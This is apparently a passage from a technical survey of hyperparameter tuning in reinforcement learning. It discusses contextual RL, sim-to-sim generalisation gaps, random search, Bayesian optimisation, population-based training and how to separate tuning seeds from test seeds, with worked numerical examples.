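Benjamins and colleagues write that they can only speculate about the reasons. One possibility is the number of inputs. In their tuning experiment, "visible" meant that the agent saw every context feature, including those that never changed. Going by the published feature lists, this would enlarge the observation from 3 numbers to 10 on Pendulum, from 6 to 20 on Acrobot and from 8 to 24 on LunarLander. The agent has to learn which new inputs to ignore, and this may take a larger network or a different learning rate.

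The size of the inputs could matter even more. LunarLander's context includes default values of 1,000 for the random push at the start and 600 for the width of the display, while its other observations are mostly within a few units of zero. The same change to a weight alters the network's signals a thousand times as much when the input is 1,000 as when it is 1. If the context values entered the network unscaled, a learning rate that worked with hidden context could easily be far too high with visible context. This would also explain why tuning failed on LunarLander but not on Pendulum and Acrobot, whose defaults are all below 30. Rescaling the inputs and tuning again would be an easy way to test this.

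Visible context can also raise the best achievable score, so a badly tuned agent can fall further short of it. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a toy example in which the context c and the action a are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose both contexts are equally common. An agent that cannot see c averages 0.5 whatever it does, so its hyperparameters make no difference. An agent that sees c can average 1, but only if its hyperparameters let it learn to choose the action that differs from c. If c is fixed at 0, hyperparameters matter again, because a badly tuned agent may not learn to choose 1 every time. In this example, varying a hidden context removes hyperparameter sensitivity altogether, so varying the context does not always amplify sensitivity.

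The remaining possibility is chance, and the design of the 2022 study makes it hard to rule out.

### What the 2022 study leaves open

Eimer and colleagues tuned each setting once, on a single seed. In the 2023 experiments on the ordinary Acrobot, configurations tuned on one seed took nearly five times as many steps on new seeds, a bigger difference than between 80 and 185 steps. Similarly, finding different schedules for hidden and visible context does not show that the two settings need different schedules, since two tuning runs in the same setting could also produce different schedules.

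The narrow variation is another reason for doubt. If masses and lengths differ by only about 10%, a policy that suits the average context should do fairly well in most of them. So an agent with hidden context could probably get much closer to 80 steps than 185, which suggests that the tuner found a poor schedule for it.

A better test would repeat the tuning several times in each setting and then swap the schedules between runs. If agents with visible context did worse with schedules tuned for hidden context than with schedules from another visible-context run, the two settings would need different hyperparameters.

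Even that would not test amplification, because the contexts varied in both halves of the comparison and the main results include no agents trained in a fixed context. The study therefore tests the effect of what the agent sees, not of how much its environment changes. Benjamins and colleagues nevertheless cite their appendix as showing that contextual RL is "an even greater challenge" for automated RL. Their other experiments show that wider variation makes a task harder to learn, but a harder task is not necessarily more sensitive to hyperparameters. If every configuration lost 30 points when gravity began to vary, the task would be harder but the differences between configurations would stay the same.

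Later research has added little evidence. Biedenkapp writes that adding context to the observation may require "vastly different hyperparameter settings", citing only the 2021 workshop version of the same study. The claim may be right, but its support still comes mainly from one small experiment.

### Hyperparameters and transfer between simulators

In a larger 2026 study, *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, Kong, Yang and colleagues examined how hyperparameters affect an agent's ability to cope with unfamiliar physics. They trained agents in MuJoCo and tested them in PyBullet, which models contact and friction differently, and then did the reverse. With four algorithms, four robot tasks, 100 configurations and three seeds in each direction, they trained 9,600 agents for 100,000 steps each.

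Their outcome measure was the generalisation gap:

$$\Delta J = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}$$

They fitted a model that predicts the gap from the configuration, then used SHAP to divide each prediction among the hyperparameters. SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory. Each hyperparameter's share is the change in the prediction when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the hyperparameters.

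Gaps were smaller with lower discount factors for all four algorithms, and with higher learning rates for PPO, A2C (an older relative of PPO) and DDPG. For DDPG, learning rates of 0.006 to 0.01 with discount factors below 0.88 gave gaps near zero, while learning rates below 0.004 with discount factors above 0.92 gave gaps of more than 400. Kong and colleagues suggest that slow learning and a long horizon make the agent overfit to the training simulator.

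There is a less flattering explanation. A robot that lies still scores about equally badly in both simulators, so its gap is near zero. Suppose one agent scores 3,000 in training and 1,500 in the test simulator, and another scores 100 in both. The second agent has the smaller gap, but anyone who had to use one of them in the test simulator would choose the first. The theory in the paper has the same weakness. For a fixed policy π and physics parameters ω, it assumes

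$$|J(\pi;\omega_S) - J(\pi;\omega_T)| \le L(\pi)\,\lVert\omega_S - \omega_T\rVert$$

where S and T are the training and test simulators and L(π) measures how strongly the policy's score depends on the physics. A useless policy can have a very small L.

The recommended configurations make this a serious concern. The predicted best was A2C with a discount factor of 0.816, a horizon of about five steps, which is very short for learning to run. The predicted worst was SAC with a discount factor of 0.989 and a learning rate of 0.0001, which are not unusual values. On HalfCheetah, the SAC agent closest to this configuration had a gap of 5,175 when moved from MuJoCo to PyBullet. It could hardly have lost that much without first learning to run well. The comparison of best and worst configurations gives only gaps, not the test scores needed to resolve the concern.

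The average gap for the A2C configurations also depends heavily on one case. Over eight combinations of task and direction, it was −133, meaning that agents did better on average in the simulator they had never seen, but without HalfCheetah's −816 it is only −35. A negative gap may just mean that the same behaviour earns more reward in the test simulator.

The study is still good evidence that hyperparameters affect the gap. But each agent trained under a single set of physical rules, so the results do not show whether the choice of hyperparameters would matter more if agents trained on many contexts.

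### A hyperparameter that exists only because contexts vary

Methods for varying contexts can bring hyperparameters of their own. In *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that takes the true context as an input, and a second network that estimates the context from the last four steps. At test time, the context is hidden and the policy uses the estimate. The estimator learns in rounds, and after each round the method deletes a random share of the stored data. Older data has gone through more rounds of deletion, so less of it remains. This helps because the older data came from worse versions of the agent.

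The share of data to keep is a new hyperparameter. Budhraja and colleagues tested four values of it in six CARL environments, with five seeds. The table gives results for an estimator with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps. Each number is a robustness gap, the proportion of reward lost in the worst test context compared with the same policy given the true context. A lower number is better.

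| Share kept | Pendulum | LunarLander | Acrobot | Mountain Car | Ant | HalfCheetah | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| All | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The best value differs between environments, but choosing it separately for each one gives an average of 0.42, only about 0.01 better than using 90% everywhere. Some of the differences within columns are probably noise.

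This cannot show whether sensitivity grows with context variation, because in a fixed context there would be nothing to estimate and no such hyperparameter to tune. It does suggest that varying contexts could make tuning harder in another way, by adding more hyperparameters.

A hidden context is much less of a problem for an agent that can infer it from recent events. When sideways gravity varied on LunarLander, Budhraja and colleagues measured a robustness gap of 0.93 with a small network without memory and 0.24 with a recurrent one.

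### Total loss and average loss

Arithmetic can settle part of the amplification question, at least when each context gets its own agent. In the earlier example with environments A and B, hyperparameter sensitivity was the average score lost by using one configuration everywhere. Suppose A and B are instead two contexts of one environment, which also has a third, C, in which the configurations score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7.

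| Configuration | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Best for each context | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Configuration 3 is still the best compromise. With only A and B, it lost 1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5 points in total compared with separate tuning, an average of 0.25 per context. With C included, it loses 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6 points in total, an average of 0.20. Adding C therefore increases sensitivity as measured by the total loss but reduces it as measured by the average.

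The total can never fall when a context is added. It can be written as

$$L(\mathcal{E}) = \min_h \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Big[\max_{h'} \Gamma(e, h') - \Gamma(e, h)\Big]$$

where Γ(e, h) is the normalised score of configuration h in context e. Each bracket is the score that h loses in one context compared with the best configuration for it, so it is zero or more. Adding a context adds such a loss to every configuration's sum, and the smallest sum cannot get smaller. The average falls whenever the total grows by less than the old average. Here the total grew by 0.1 and the old average was 0.25.

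The hyperparameter sensitivity measure averages the performance lost in each context by sharing one configuration. As a study adds contexts, sensitivity could therefore fall while the total loss keeps rising. The total is more relevant to someone who has to run an agent in every context, and the average is more relevant to someone who will face one context drawn at random.

### One agent for all contexts

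This proof assumes that a separate agent trains in each context, so adding C leaves the scores in A and B unchanged. If one agent trains on all the contexts, adding C changes the data it learns from. Its scores in A and B may fall, as scores did for the CartPole agent that trained on 64 pole lengths, or rise if what it learns in C is also useful in A and B. The total loss is then not certain to grow.

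Training a single agent on all the contexts also changes the tuning problem. Separate agents can each have their own configuration, so we can ask what they lose by sharing one, but a single agent has only one configuration at a time, however many contexts there are. Patterson and colleagues distinguish within-environment sensitivity, which is how much the choice of configuration matters in one environment, from across-environment sensitivity, which is how much the best configuration differs between environments. Across-environment sensitivity is relevant when each context has its own agent. When one agent trains on all the contexts, the whole family of contexts acts as a single environment, and amplification would mean that within-environment sensitivity grows as the family becomes more varied.

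### An experiment that would measure amplification

A direct test would train single agents on families of increasing width w, where w = 0 means a fixed context. Every width would use the same randomly drawn configurations and the same amount of training. Let J_w(h) be the average score over test contexts of agents that trained at width w with configuration h. A suitable normalised score is

$$\Gamma_w(h) = \frac{J_w(h) - J_w^{\text{random}}}{\max_{h'} J_w(h') - J_w^{\text{random}}}$$

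so that a random policy scores 0 and the best configuration at that width scores 1. This is necessary because variation can lower every score at once. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), for example, warns that training a robot on widely different dynamics can make its policy cautious even under normal conditions.

Two quantities would then capture what people might mean by amplification:

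$$S(w) = 1 - \operatorname{median}_h \Gamma_w(h), \qquad T(w) = 1 - \Gamma_w(h_0^*)$$

S(w) is the loss from using a typical configuration instead of the best one. T(w) is the loss from using h₀\*, the configuration that was best in the fixed context. S and T can change independently. For example, if the best learning rate shifted as contexts varied but the share of bad learning rates stayed the same, T would rise and S would not.

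Seed noise could be mistaken for amplification, because varying contexts probably make scores noisier, which increases maximisation bias. The experimenter should therefore choose the best configurations with one set of seeds and measure the losses with another. Reporting the losses on the original scale would also be sensible, since normalised scores become unreliable when even the best agent barely beats a random policy, as in Biedenkapp's toy example with hidden context.

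Experiments at each width should include both agents that can see the context and agents that can't, even at w = 0. There the context is fixed, so the extra inputs are constant and give the agent no useful information. If they still made tuning harder, the likely cause would be the number or size of the inputs. If tuning became harder only as the contexts spread out, the variation in context would be the better explanation.

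This would take 18,000 training runs, with three environments, three widths, hidden and visible context, 100 configurations and ten seeds. Omi and colleagues trained about nine times as many policies for JumpStart, although theirs learned offline. The results would apply only to the environments tested, a limit that *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* states for its own measure. That paper also repeats its analysis using scores from the end of training, which would be useful here too. If the losses grew with w when averaged over the whole run but not at the end, the wrong hyperparameters would only be slowing the agents' learning.

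## Head-to-head tests of automated tuning methods

Random search is a simple automated tuner that draws, say, 100 configurations at random and keeps the best. More elaborate tuners are designed to find an equally good configuration with fewer training runs. In direct comparisons, some have matched careful hand-tuning with a fraction of the compute, but no method has been best in every comparison, and random search is hard to beat. Scores also tend to drop, sometimes drastically, when someone retrains the chosen configuration with new seeds.

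### Grids, random search and Bayesian optimisation

Grid search trains an agent on every combination of a few chosen values. Covering SAC's seven hyperparameters at three values each takes 2,187 runs but tests only three learning rates. If the good learning rates lie between those values, none of the runs will use one. Adding an eighth hyperparameter triples the number of runs, even if it turns out not to matter.

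Random search draws each value independently from a range, so 2,187 runs would test 2,187 different learning rates. The chance that at least one of n random configurations is among the best 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, regardless of the number of hyperparameters. This chance is 56% for 16 runs and 96% for 64. The best 5% may still be poor if hardly any configuration works. If scores are noisy, the best configuration tried may not get the highest score.

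Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. *Learning to Score* (2026), a paper on tuning the software that assigns computing jobs to machines, describes the standard form. After some initial trials, the tuner fits a surrogate model, often a Gaussian process. For any untried configuration h, the model gives a predicted score m(h) and the uncertainty of that prediction, s(h). An acquisition function then ranks the candidates, for example by

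$$a(h) = m(h) + \kappa\, s(h)$$

Suppose κ = 0.5. A configuration with a predicted score of 70 and an uncertainty of 4 gets 72, while one with a predicted score of 60 and an uncertainty of 30 gets 75. The tuner tries the second one because its actual score could be much higher than predicted. It then adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats.

SMAC, a popular package, uses a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as its model. The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) models good and bad trials separately and favours values more typical of the good trials. Omi and colleagues used TPE alongside random search to tune their offline agents.

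The models used in Bayesian optimisation need data before they can guide the search. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2026), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, point out that the method typically begins with as many random trials as there are hyperparameters. With nine hyperparameters and a budget of eight runs, all eight runs would be random trials and the model would never be used.

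### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving avoids training every configuration to the end by dropping the weaker half at each stage. With eight configurations, it might train all of them for an eighth of the normal length, continue the best four to a quarter and the best two to a half, and finish only the best one. This takes 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 full runs instead of eight. However, it can drop a configuration that starts slowly but would have performed best by the end.

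Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating successive halving from different starting points, for example many short runs or a few long ones. It still draws configurations at random. DEHB replaces the random draws with differential evolution, which makes a new configuration by adding a scaled difference between two existing configurations to a third, then mixing the result with another. ASHA keeps the random draws but adapts successive halving to run on many machines in parallel.

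### One round of population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) changes hyperparameters during training. Suppose four agents with different learning rates and entropy coefficients train for a million steps each, and the tuner then ranks them by score.

| Agent | Learning rate | Entropy coefficient | Score | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0003 | 0.010 | 900 | Continues unchanged |
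| B | 0.0010 | 0.003 | 650 | Continues unchanged |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 400 | Continues unchanged |
| D | 0.0030 | 0.001 | 150 | Becomes an altered copy of A |

A common rule replaces the bottom quarter of the population with copies of the top quarter, which here means one agent. The tuner replaces D's weights and hyperparameters with A's, then changes the copied hyperparameters slightly. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, one option is to multiply each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8 at random. D might get a learning rate of 0.0003 × 1.2 = 0.00036 and an entropy coefficient of 0.010 × 0.8 = 0.008.

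All four agents now train for another million steps, with D starting from a network that already scores 900. Suppose D reaches 1,300 and A reaches 1,200. D's network is now the best. It trained with a learning rate of 0.0003 in the first round and 0.00036 in the second, and that sequence is the schedule PBT has found so far. The schedule excludes D's original learning rate of 0.003 because the network trained with that rate no longer exists.

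The whole process uses as much computation as four full training runs. If the agents train in parallel, it takes about as long as one run.

PB2 replaces the random multiplication with Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process that predicts how much each agent's score will change during a round from the hyperparameters and the time, then uses these predictions to choose new values for the copies. According to Eimer and colleagues, ordinary PBT has worked well only with more than about 64 agents, while PB2 can work with as few as 4.

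*Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced BGT, also written BG-PBT, which extends the same approach to the network architecture and categorical hyperparameters. It starts with more agents than it needs and keeps the best after the first round. When progress stalls, it starts a new generation of networks and first trains them to imitate the old ones, so that what the agents have learned can transfer to a different architecture.

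### Tuners against hand-tuned baselines

In their 2023 study, Eimer and colleagues first gave DEHB, PB2 and random search ten full runs each to tune PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum. They repeated each search five times. The table shows the average cost on the tuning seeds for searches over all the hyperparameters. Lower is better, and the last row shows the best single seed from sweeps of 125 runs per environment.

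| Method | Acrobot | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 71 | 112 |
| PB2 | 305 | 78 |
| Random search | 83 | 144 |
| Best seed in the sweeps | 81 | 117 |

PB2 had the best result on Pendulum and by far the worst on Acrobot. It can change hyperparameters during training, but in most of its runs with larger search spaces it changed the configuration at most once.

The main comparison used harder tasks. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on three Brax robots (Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid) and IDAAC, a specialised algorithm, on three Procgen games (Bigfish, Climber and Plunder). Each tuner had a budget of 16 or 64 full runs. IDAAC's inventors had used 810 runs to tune it by hand, but it is unknown how much tuning went into the Brax baseline. Eimer and colleagues repeated each search three times, using five tuning seeds, and tested the winning configurations on ten new seeds. The table gives the average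 rank over the three tasks in each benchmark, where 1 is best.

| Method | Brax, 16 runs | Brax, 64 runs | Procgen, 16 runs | Procgen, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Random search | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| PB2 | – | – | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| BGT | – | – | 3.8 | 2.7 |

DEHB ranked first in every column, but its lead over the baseline was small. With 64 runs, DEHB ranked first on all three tasks in each benchmark, so the baseline's average rank of 1.3 means the baseline tied with DEHB on two tasks and came second on the third. The results are good evidence that DEHB can match hand-tuning, but weaker evidence that it does better.

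How much computation DEHB saved depends on what counts as a run. If the 64 runs were single training runs, they are 8% of 810. If each was a configuration trained on all five tuning seeds, DEHB used up to 320 training runs, or about 40%. That is still a large saving, and searching over many hyperparameters also takes less human effort than choosing values by hand. The tuners' own calculations took under five minutes, except for BGT with the larger budget, which took almost two hours.

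The population methods did poorly overall. On Brax, BGT found a good configuration in only one search, which was on Ant. Eimer and colleagues did not let it restart after failures because restarts would have exceeded the budget, and they expected it to do much better with more runs. PB2 matched the hand-tuned baseline on Procgen with 16 runs, but on Bigfish one of its configurations did about five times worse on new seeds than in tuning.

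### Overfitting to tuning seeds

Eimer and colleagues studied this drop more closely on Acrobot and Pendulum by varying how many seeds the tuner used to evaluate each configuration. The table gives the costs for PPO on Acrobot, where an agent that never reaches the target height receives a cost of 500.

| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning | Random search, new seeds |
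|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

With one tuning seed, random search scored slightly worse than DEHB during tuning but far better on new seeds, so choosing between them by tuning score would have meant picking the worse method.

Luck can explain DEHB's result with one seed, but not plausibly its result with five. If a configuration either solves Acrobot in about 75 steps or fails and scores 500, an average of 341 means that it fails on about 63% of seeds, so a single success during tuning is unremarkable. With five seeds, the average of 465 means failure on about 92% of seeds. Such a configuration would succeed on all five tuning seeds about four times in a million, and DEHB's small budget did not allow nearly enough attempts to make that likely. Eimer and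 colleagues suggest that using more seeds makes the search itself harder, which would explain why DEHB's tuning score worsened to 156 with ten seeds, but not why its configurations did so much worse on new ones. Some other difference between the tuning and test runs may have contributed.

Tuning on more seeds helped random search on Acrobot, where the gap between tuning and test costs was gone with ten seeds. On Pendulum, all three tuners did better on new seeds after tuning on three seeds than on one, but worse with five than with three. PB2's cost on new seeds was 841 with one tuning seed, 171 with three and 661 with five. Each figure averages only five searches, so one or two failed searches can account for differences this large.

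### A protocol for tuning and testing

The remedy is to use one set of seeds to choose a configuration and a different set to report its score:

$$\hat h = \arg\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{|S_{\text{tune}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{tune}}} G(h, s), \qquad \text{reported score} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{test}}} G(\hat h, s)$$

Here G(h, s) is the return with configuration h and seed s, and no seed belongs to both sets.

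Eimer and colleagues recommend seven steps:

1. Divide the seeds, and any variations of the environment, into a tuning set and a test set.
2. Choose a range for every hyperparameter that is likely to matter.
3. Choose a tuner.
4. Fix its budget.
5. Choose the score to optimise, averaged over enough episodes to be reliable.
6. Run the tuner on the tuning set with several seeds.
7. Retrain the winning configurations on the test set and report those results.

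In a comparison of RL algorithms, every algorithm, including the baselines, should get the same tuning budget and the same test seeds. Otherwise a new algorithm may win only because its inventors tuned it more thoroughly or reported its score on the tuning seeds.

For the second step, Omi and colleagues checked whether their ranges were wide enough. They counted the configurations with at least one value within 5% of either end of its range, then compared the best tenth of configurations with the full set. This comparison is necessary because, with seven hyperparameters drawn uniformly, 52% of configurations would have a value near an end by chance. Good configurations did not cluster near the ends.

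Using more seeds per configuration means testing fewer configurations on the same budget, since 60 training runs can cover 60 configurations with one seed each or 12 with five. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a paper on RL agents that can consult an expert, had a generous budget. It gave each algorithm 30 trials of 20 seeds, or up to 600 training runs, though the tuner could stop weak trials early. The final evaluation used 100 new seeds on three tasks and 50 on a fourth, where GPU memory was the limit. The paper's own algorithm had two extra hyperparameters to tune but got no extra trials.

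Testing a chosen configuration on even 100 seeds measures only how reliable that configuration is. Measuring how reliably the tuner finds good configurations requires repeating the whole search, so Eimer and colleagues ran each search three or five times.

### ARLBench and the strength of random search

Comparing tuners takes a lot of compute because the searches are repeated. Becktepe and colleagues designed ARLBench to reduce the compute needed. Using their data on random configurations, they looked for a few environments in which a configuration's ranks predict its average rank over the full set. Five of 21 environments were enough for PPO (with a correlation of 0.95), five of 13 for DQN, and four of eight for SAC. With these smaller sets and faster code, testing a tuner that has a budget of 32 full runs takes 937 GPU hours, compared with 8,163 for a standard RL library on all the environments.

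Becktepe and colleagues then compared random search, PBT, SMAC, and SMAC combined with Hyperband, giving each tuner 32 full runs. The two versions of SMAC had the best average scores, but only because they did better on DQN. The four tuners did not clearly differ on PPO, and random search did about as well as SMAC on SAC. This surprised the researchers, because SMAC typically beats random search in supervised learning. PBT did worst overall, as it had in earlier comparisons.

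Their explanation is that RL landscapes can be too rugged for standard tuners. On CartPole, for example, DQN configurations with high returns were next to others that almost failed, even with returns averaged over ten seeds. This contrasts with the smooth curves in Eimer and colleagues' sweeps, though those varied one hyperparameter at a time.

At least two other explanations are possible. For most combinations of algorithm and environment, only two to four hyperparameters accounted for 5% or more of the variation in performance, and random search covers a few important hyperparameters well. With 32 runs, it has an 81% chance of trying at least one of the best 5% of configurations, so a more sophisticated tuner has limited room to improve on it. The comparison may also have been too small to detect moderate differences, since it used only five searches per tuner according to the main text,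 or three according to a caption.

### Why populations become greedy

PBT selects agents by their current scores, which can favor short-term gains over long-term performance. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Lowering it often improves performance immediately, so PBT keeps lowering it from the start, whereas good hand-designed schedules often keep it high for much of training.

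Suppose a high learning rate adds 100 points per round. Switching to a low one adds 150 points in the first round, because the network settles down, but only 20 in each round after that. After one round, the agent with the low rate leads by 150 to 100, and PBT copies it. After ten rounds, the low rate would have produced 330 points and the high rate 1,000. The best schedule would keep the rate high for nine rounds and lower it in the tenth, for a total of 1,050. PBT is unlikely to find this schedule if it has already eliminated every agent with a high learning rate.

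Better modelling does not necessarily solve the problem. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five versions of PBT on image classification and RL. The versions with Bayesian optimisation tended to be greedier, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and no version was best on every task. Earlier work had claimed that the Bayesian versions' results approach those of the best possible schedule, but Chebykin and colleagues found that the mathematics guarantees only that they approach those of the greedy schedule.

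Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, showed how much the greediness of population-based training (PBT) can hurt its performance in long runs. They tuned PPO's learning rate and entropy coefficient on five Brax robots, with 32 agents and selection every million steps. PBT roughly matched or beat random search on most tasks after 50 million steps, but was clearly worse on four of the five after a billion.

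| Task | Random search | PBT | Multiple-Frequencies PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Their remedy, in the last column, divides the agents into four groups of eight, which undergo selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Weak agents can be replaced with copies from other groups. Copies from a slower group to a faster one include both weights and hyperparameters, but copies in the other direction include only weights, so that a learning rate chosen for short-term gains cannot spread to the slower groups. Performance fell when Doulazmi and colleagues removed this restriction.

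### Good schedules or good networks?

PBT may score well because it found a good hyperparameter schedule or because it repeatedly copied networks that happened to learn well. The second effect can be large. If 32 independent agents use the same hyperparameters and their scores are normally distributed, the best agent will on average score about two standard deviations above the mean. Copying the leaders during training can raise the best score further, because agents then continue from the luckiest network so far.

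Doulazmi and colleagues isolated the effect of selecting networks by fixing every agent's hyperparameters at default values and copying only weights. Their method still clearly outperformed 32 independently trained agents. With hyperparameters fixed, ordinary PBT also beat the independent agents on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but it did worse on both tasks when it tuned the hyperparameters as well.

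In the opposite test, an experimenter uses the winning agent's schedule to train a new network from scratch, without a population. Ray, a software library with a widely used version of PBT, includes a tool for this. Chebykin and colleagues tried it with schedules from Iterated PBT, their own variant, and with configurations found by ASHA. The Humanoid rows give PPO's score and the other rows give accuracy in per cent.

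| Task and tuner | Original result | New networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, Iterated PBT | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 images, Iterated PBT | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST images, Iterated PBT | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Humanoid, Iterated PBT | 9,272 | 6,939 |
| Humanoid, ASHA | 8,241 | 6,197 |

The schedules worked just as well for new image classifiers, but the score on Humanoid fell by 25%. Scores also became much less consistent, with the middle half ranging from 4,372 to 8,887. Chebykin and colleagues conclude that in unstable settings such as RL, it may be better to think of PBT as a way to train networks than as a way to find hyperparameters.

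The ASHA row complicates this conclusion. ASHA never copies one agent's network into another, yet its score also fell by 25%. Much of the drop may therefore come from picking a winner among noisy runs, which is not specific to population-based methods. The schedules from Iterated PBT still outscored ASHA's after retraining, which suggests that they had some value, although the ranges overlap and this is only one RL task.

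A more decisive experiment would use new seeds and equal tuning budgets to compare a replayed schedule, the best fixed configuration, and a population that copies networks but keeps that fixed configuration. The result matters a lot to someone who hopes to reuse the hyperparameters, but less to someone who needs one good agent for one task, since a network that trained well by luck works as well as any other.

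### A theory of large populations

Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, analysed when a population should converge on good hyperparameters. In their model, weights change quickly through training and hyperparameters change slowly through selection and random mutation. If training is fast enough, the weights settle into a stable distribution μ(θ | h) for each configuration h before selection has much effect. Selection then acts on the average score

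$$\bar F(h) = \int F(\theta, h)\,\mu(\theta \mid h)\,d\theta$$

where F(θ, h) is the score of a network with weights θ. A single lucky network no longer matters. They prove that if m(t) is the population's average configuration at time t and h\* is the best one,

$$|m(t) - h^*|^2 \le e^{-t}\,|m(0) - h^*|^2 + (1 - e^{-t})\,\frac{\text{tol}}{2}$$

The first term shrinks exponentially, and the second can be as small as desired if selection is strong enough. The proof assumes an extremely large population, a single best configuration and a starting population whose range includes that configuration.

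The fast-training assumption removes the main difficulty that Doulazmi and colleagues describe. If weights always settle into a distribution that depends only on the current hyperparameters, an early drop in the learning rate does no lasting harm, because the network recovers once the rate rises again. In deep RL, however, agents often get stuck, and earlier data and lost plasticity can affect them for a long time. The theorem also concerns a single best configuration, whereas the usual argument for PBT is that the best values change during training.

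Borghi and colleagues tested the theory on two simple mathematical functions and on DQN agents learning CartPole. The good configurations did concentrate in one region after 30 rounds of selection, but this was with 500 agents, far more than the 8 to 64 in the tuner comparisons. Ranking agents by their average return over several recent episodes, instead of the latest one, made learning faster and more stable, and this could be useful with smaller populations too.

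### What a tuner's own hyperparameters cost

Tuners have hyperparameters too. For PBT, they include the population size, the time between selections, the share of agents to replace and the size of the random changes. By default, Ray replaces the bottom 25% of agents and multiplies values by 1.2 or 0.8, except that 25% of the time it draws a new value from the original range. Its default interval between selections is 60 seconds, not a number of training steps, so the same settings can produce a different search on a faster computer.

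The interval matters a great deal. When Doulazmi and colleagues ran ordinary PBT at four different intervals, 50 million steps worked best on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Chebykin and colleagues tested intervals of 1%, 3.3%, 10% and 33.3% of the training budget, with eight agents. Most versions of PBT did best with the longer intervals on Humanoid and the shorter ones on Hopper. Trying all four intervals on a new task would increase the compute from 8 full runs to 32, the entire budget for a search in ARLBench.

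Early stopping involves a similar choice about how much of the budget to use on short runs. In the same experiments, SMAC with early stopping did no better than random search, probably because it used much of its budget on short runs, which worked on Hopper but not on Humanoid. A user could change the allocation for each task, but finding a suitable one takes further runs.

Iterated PBT is designed to avoid this extra computation by adjusting the interval during the search. The interval starts at 1% of the budget and doubles whenever progress stalls. At each restart, half the networks start from scratch, and the others keep their old weights, multiplied by 0.2 and with random noise added. On four image tasks and four Brax robots, Iterated PBT beat every older version of PBT when none of them had a tuned interval. When the older versions could use their best interval for each task, which took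 four times the compute, it still beat all of them except BGT, which scored slightly higher by a margin that could be chance. It also clearly outperformed random search, ASHA and SMAC over the eight tasks.

Iterated PBT still has hyperparameters, such as how many rounds without improvement trigger a restart. Chebykin and colleagues used the same values for all eight tasks, so a user might not have to tune them. However, they chose the number of rounds by trying three values on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Humanoid, three of the eight tasks, so the defaults may suit a new environment less well.

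## Trials of tuning for unseen contexts

A tuner usually looks for the highest score in the training environment, but it can instead favour agents that do well in unseen contexts. Such methods have produced agents that cope with unfamiliar physics and unfamiliar games. It is less clear that the tuning is responsible, because simply training on a better mix of contexts often brings similar gains.

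### Training, validation and test contexts

As in other automated RL, an inner loop trains the agent and an outer loop changes some part of the training, h. The difference is that the outer loop scores each agent, whose weights are θ, on validation contexts that are separate from the training contexts:

$$h^* \in \arg\max_h\ J_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(h)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(h) \in \arg\max_\theta\ J_{\text{train}}(\theta; h)$$

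Here h can stand for hyperparameters, the reward function or the choice of training tasks. The agent is never trained on the validation contexts, and the tuner receives only the agent's scores on them.

Suppose a tuner compares two configurations for a pendulum controller that trains only under Earth's gravity. The validation and test contexts have weaker and stronger gravity, and scores run from 0 to 100.

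| Configuration | Training score | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 55 | 52 |
| B | 88 | 74 | 70 |

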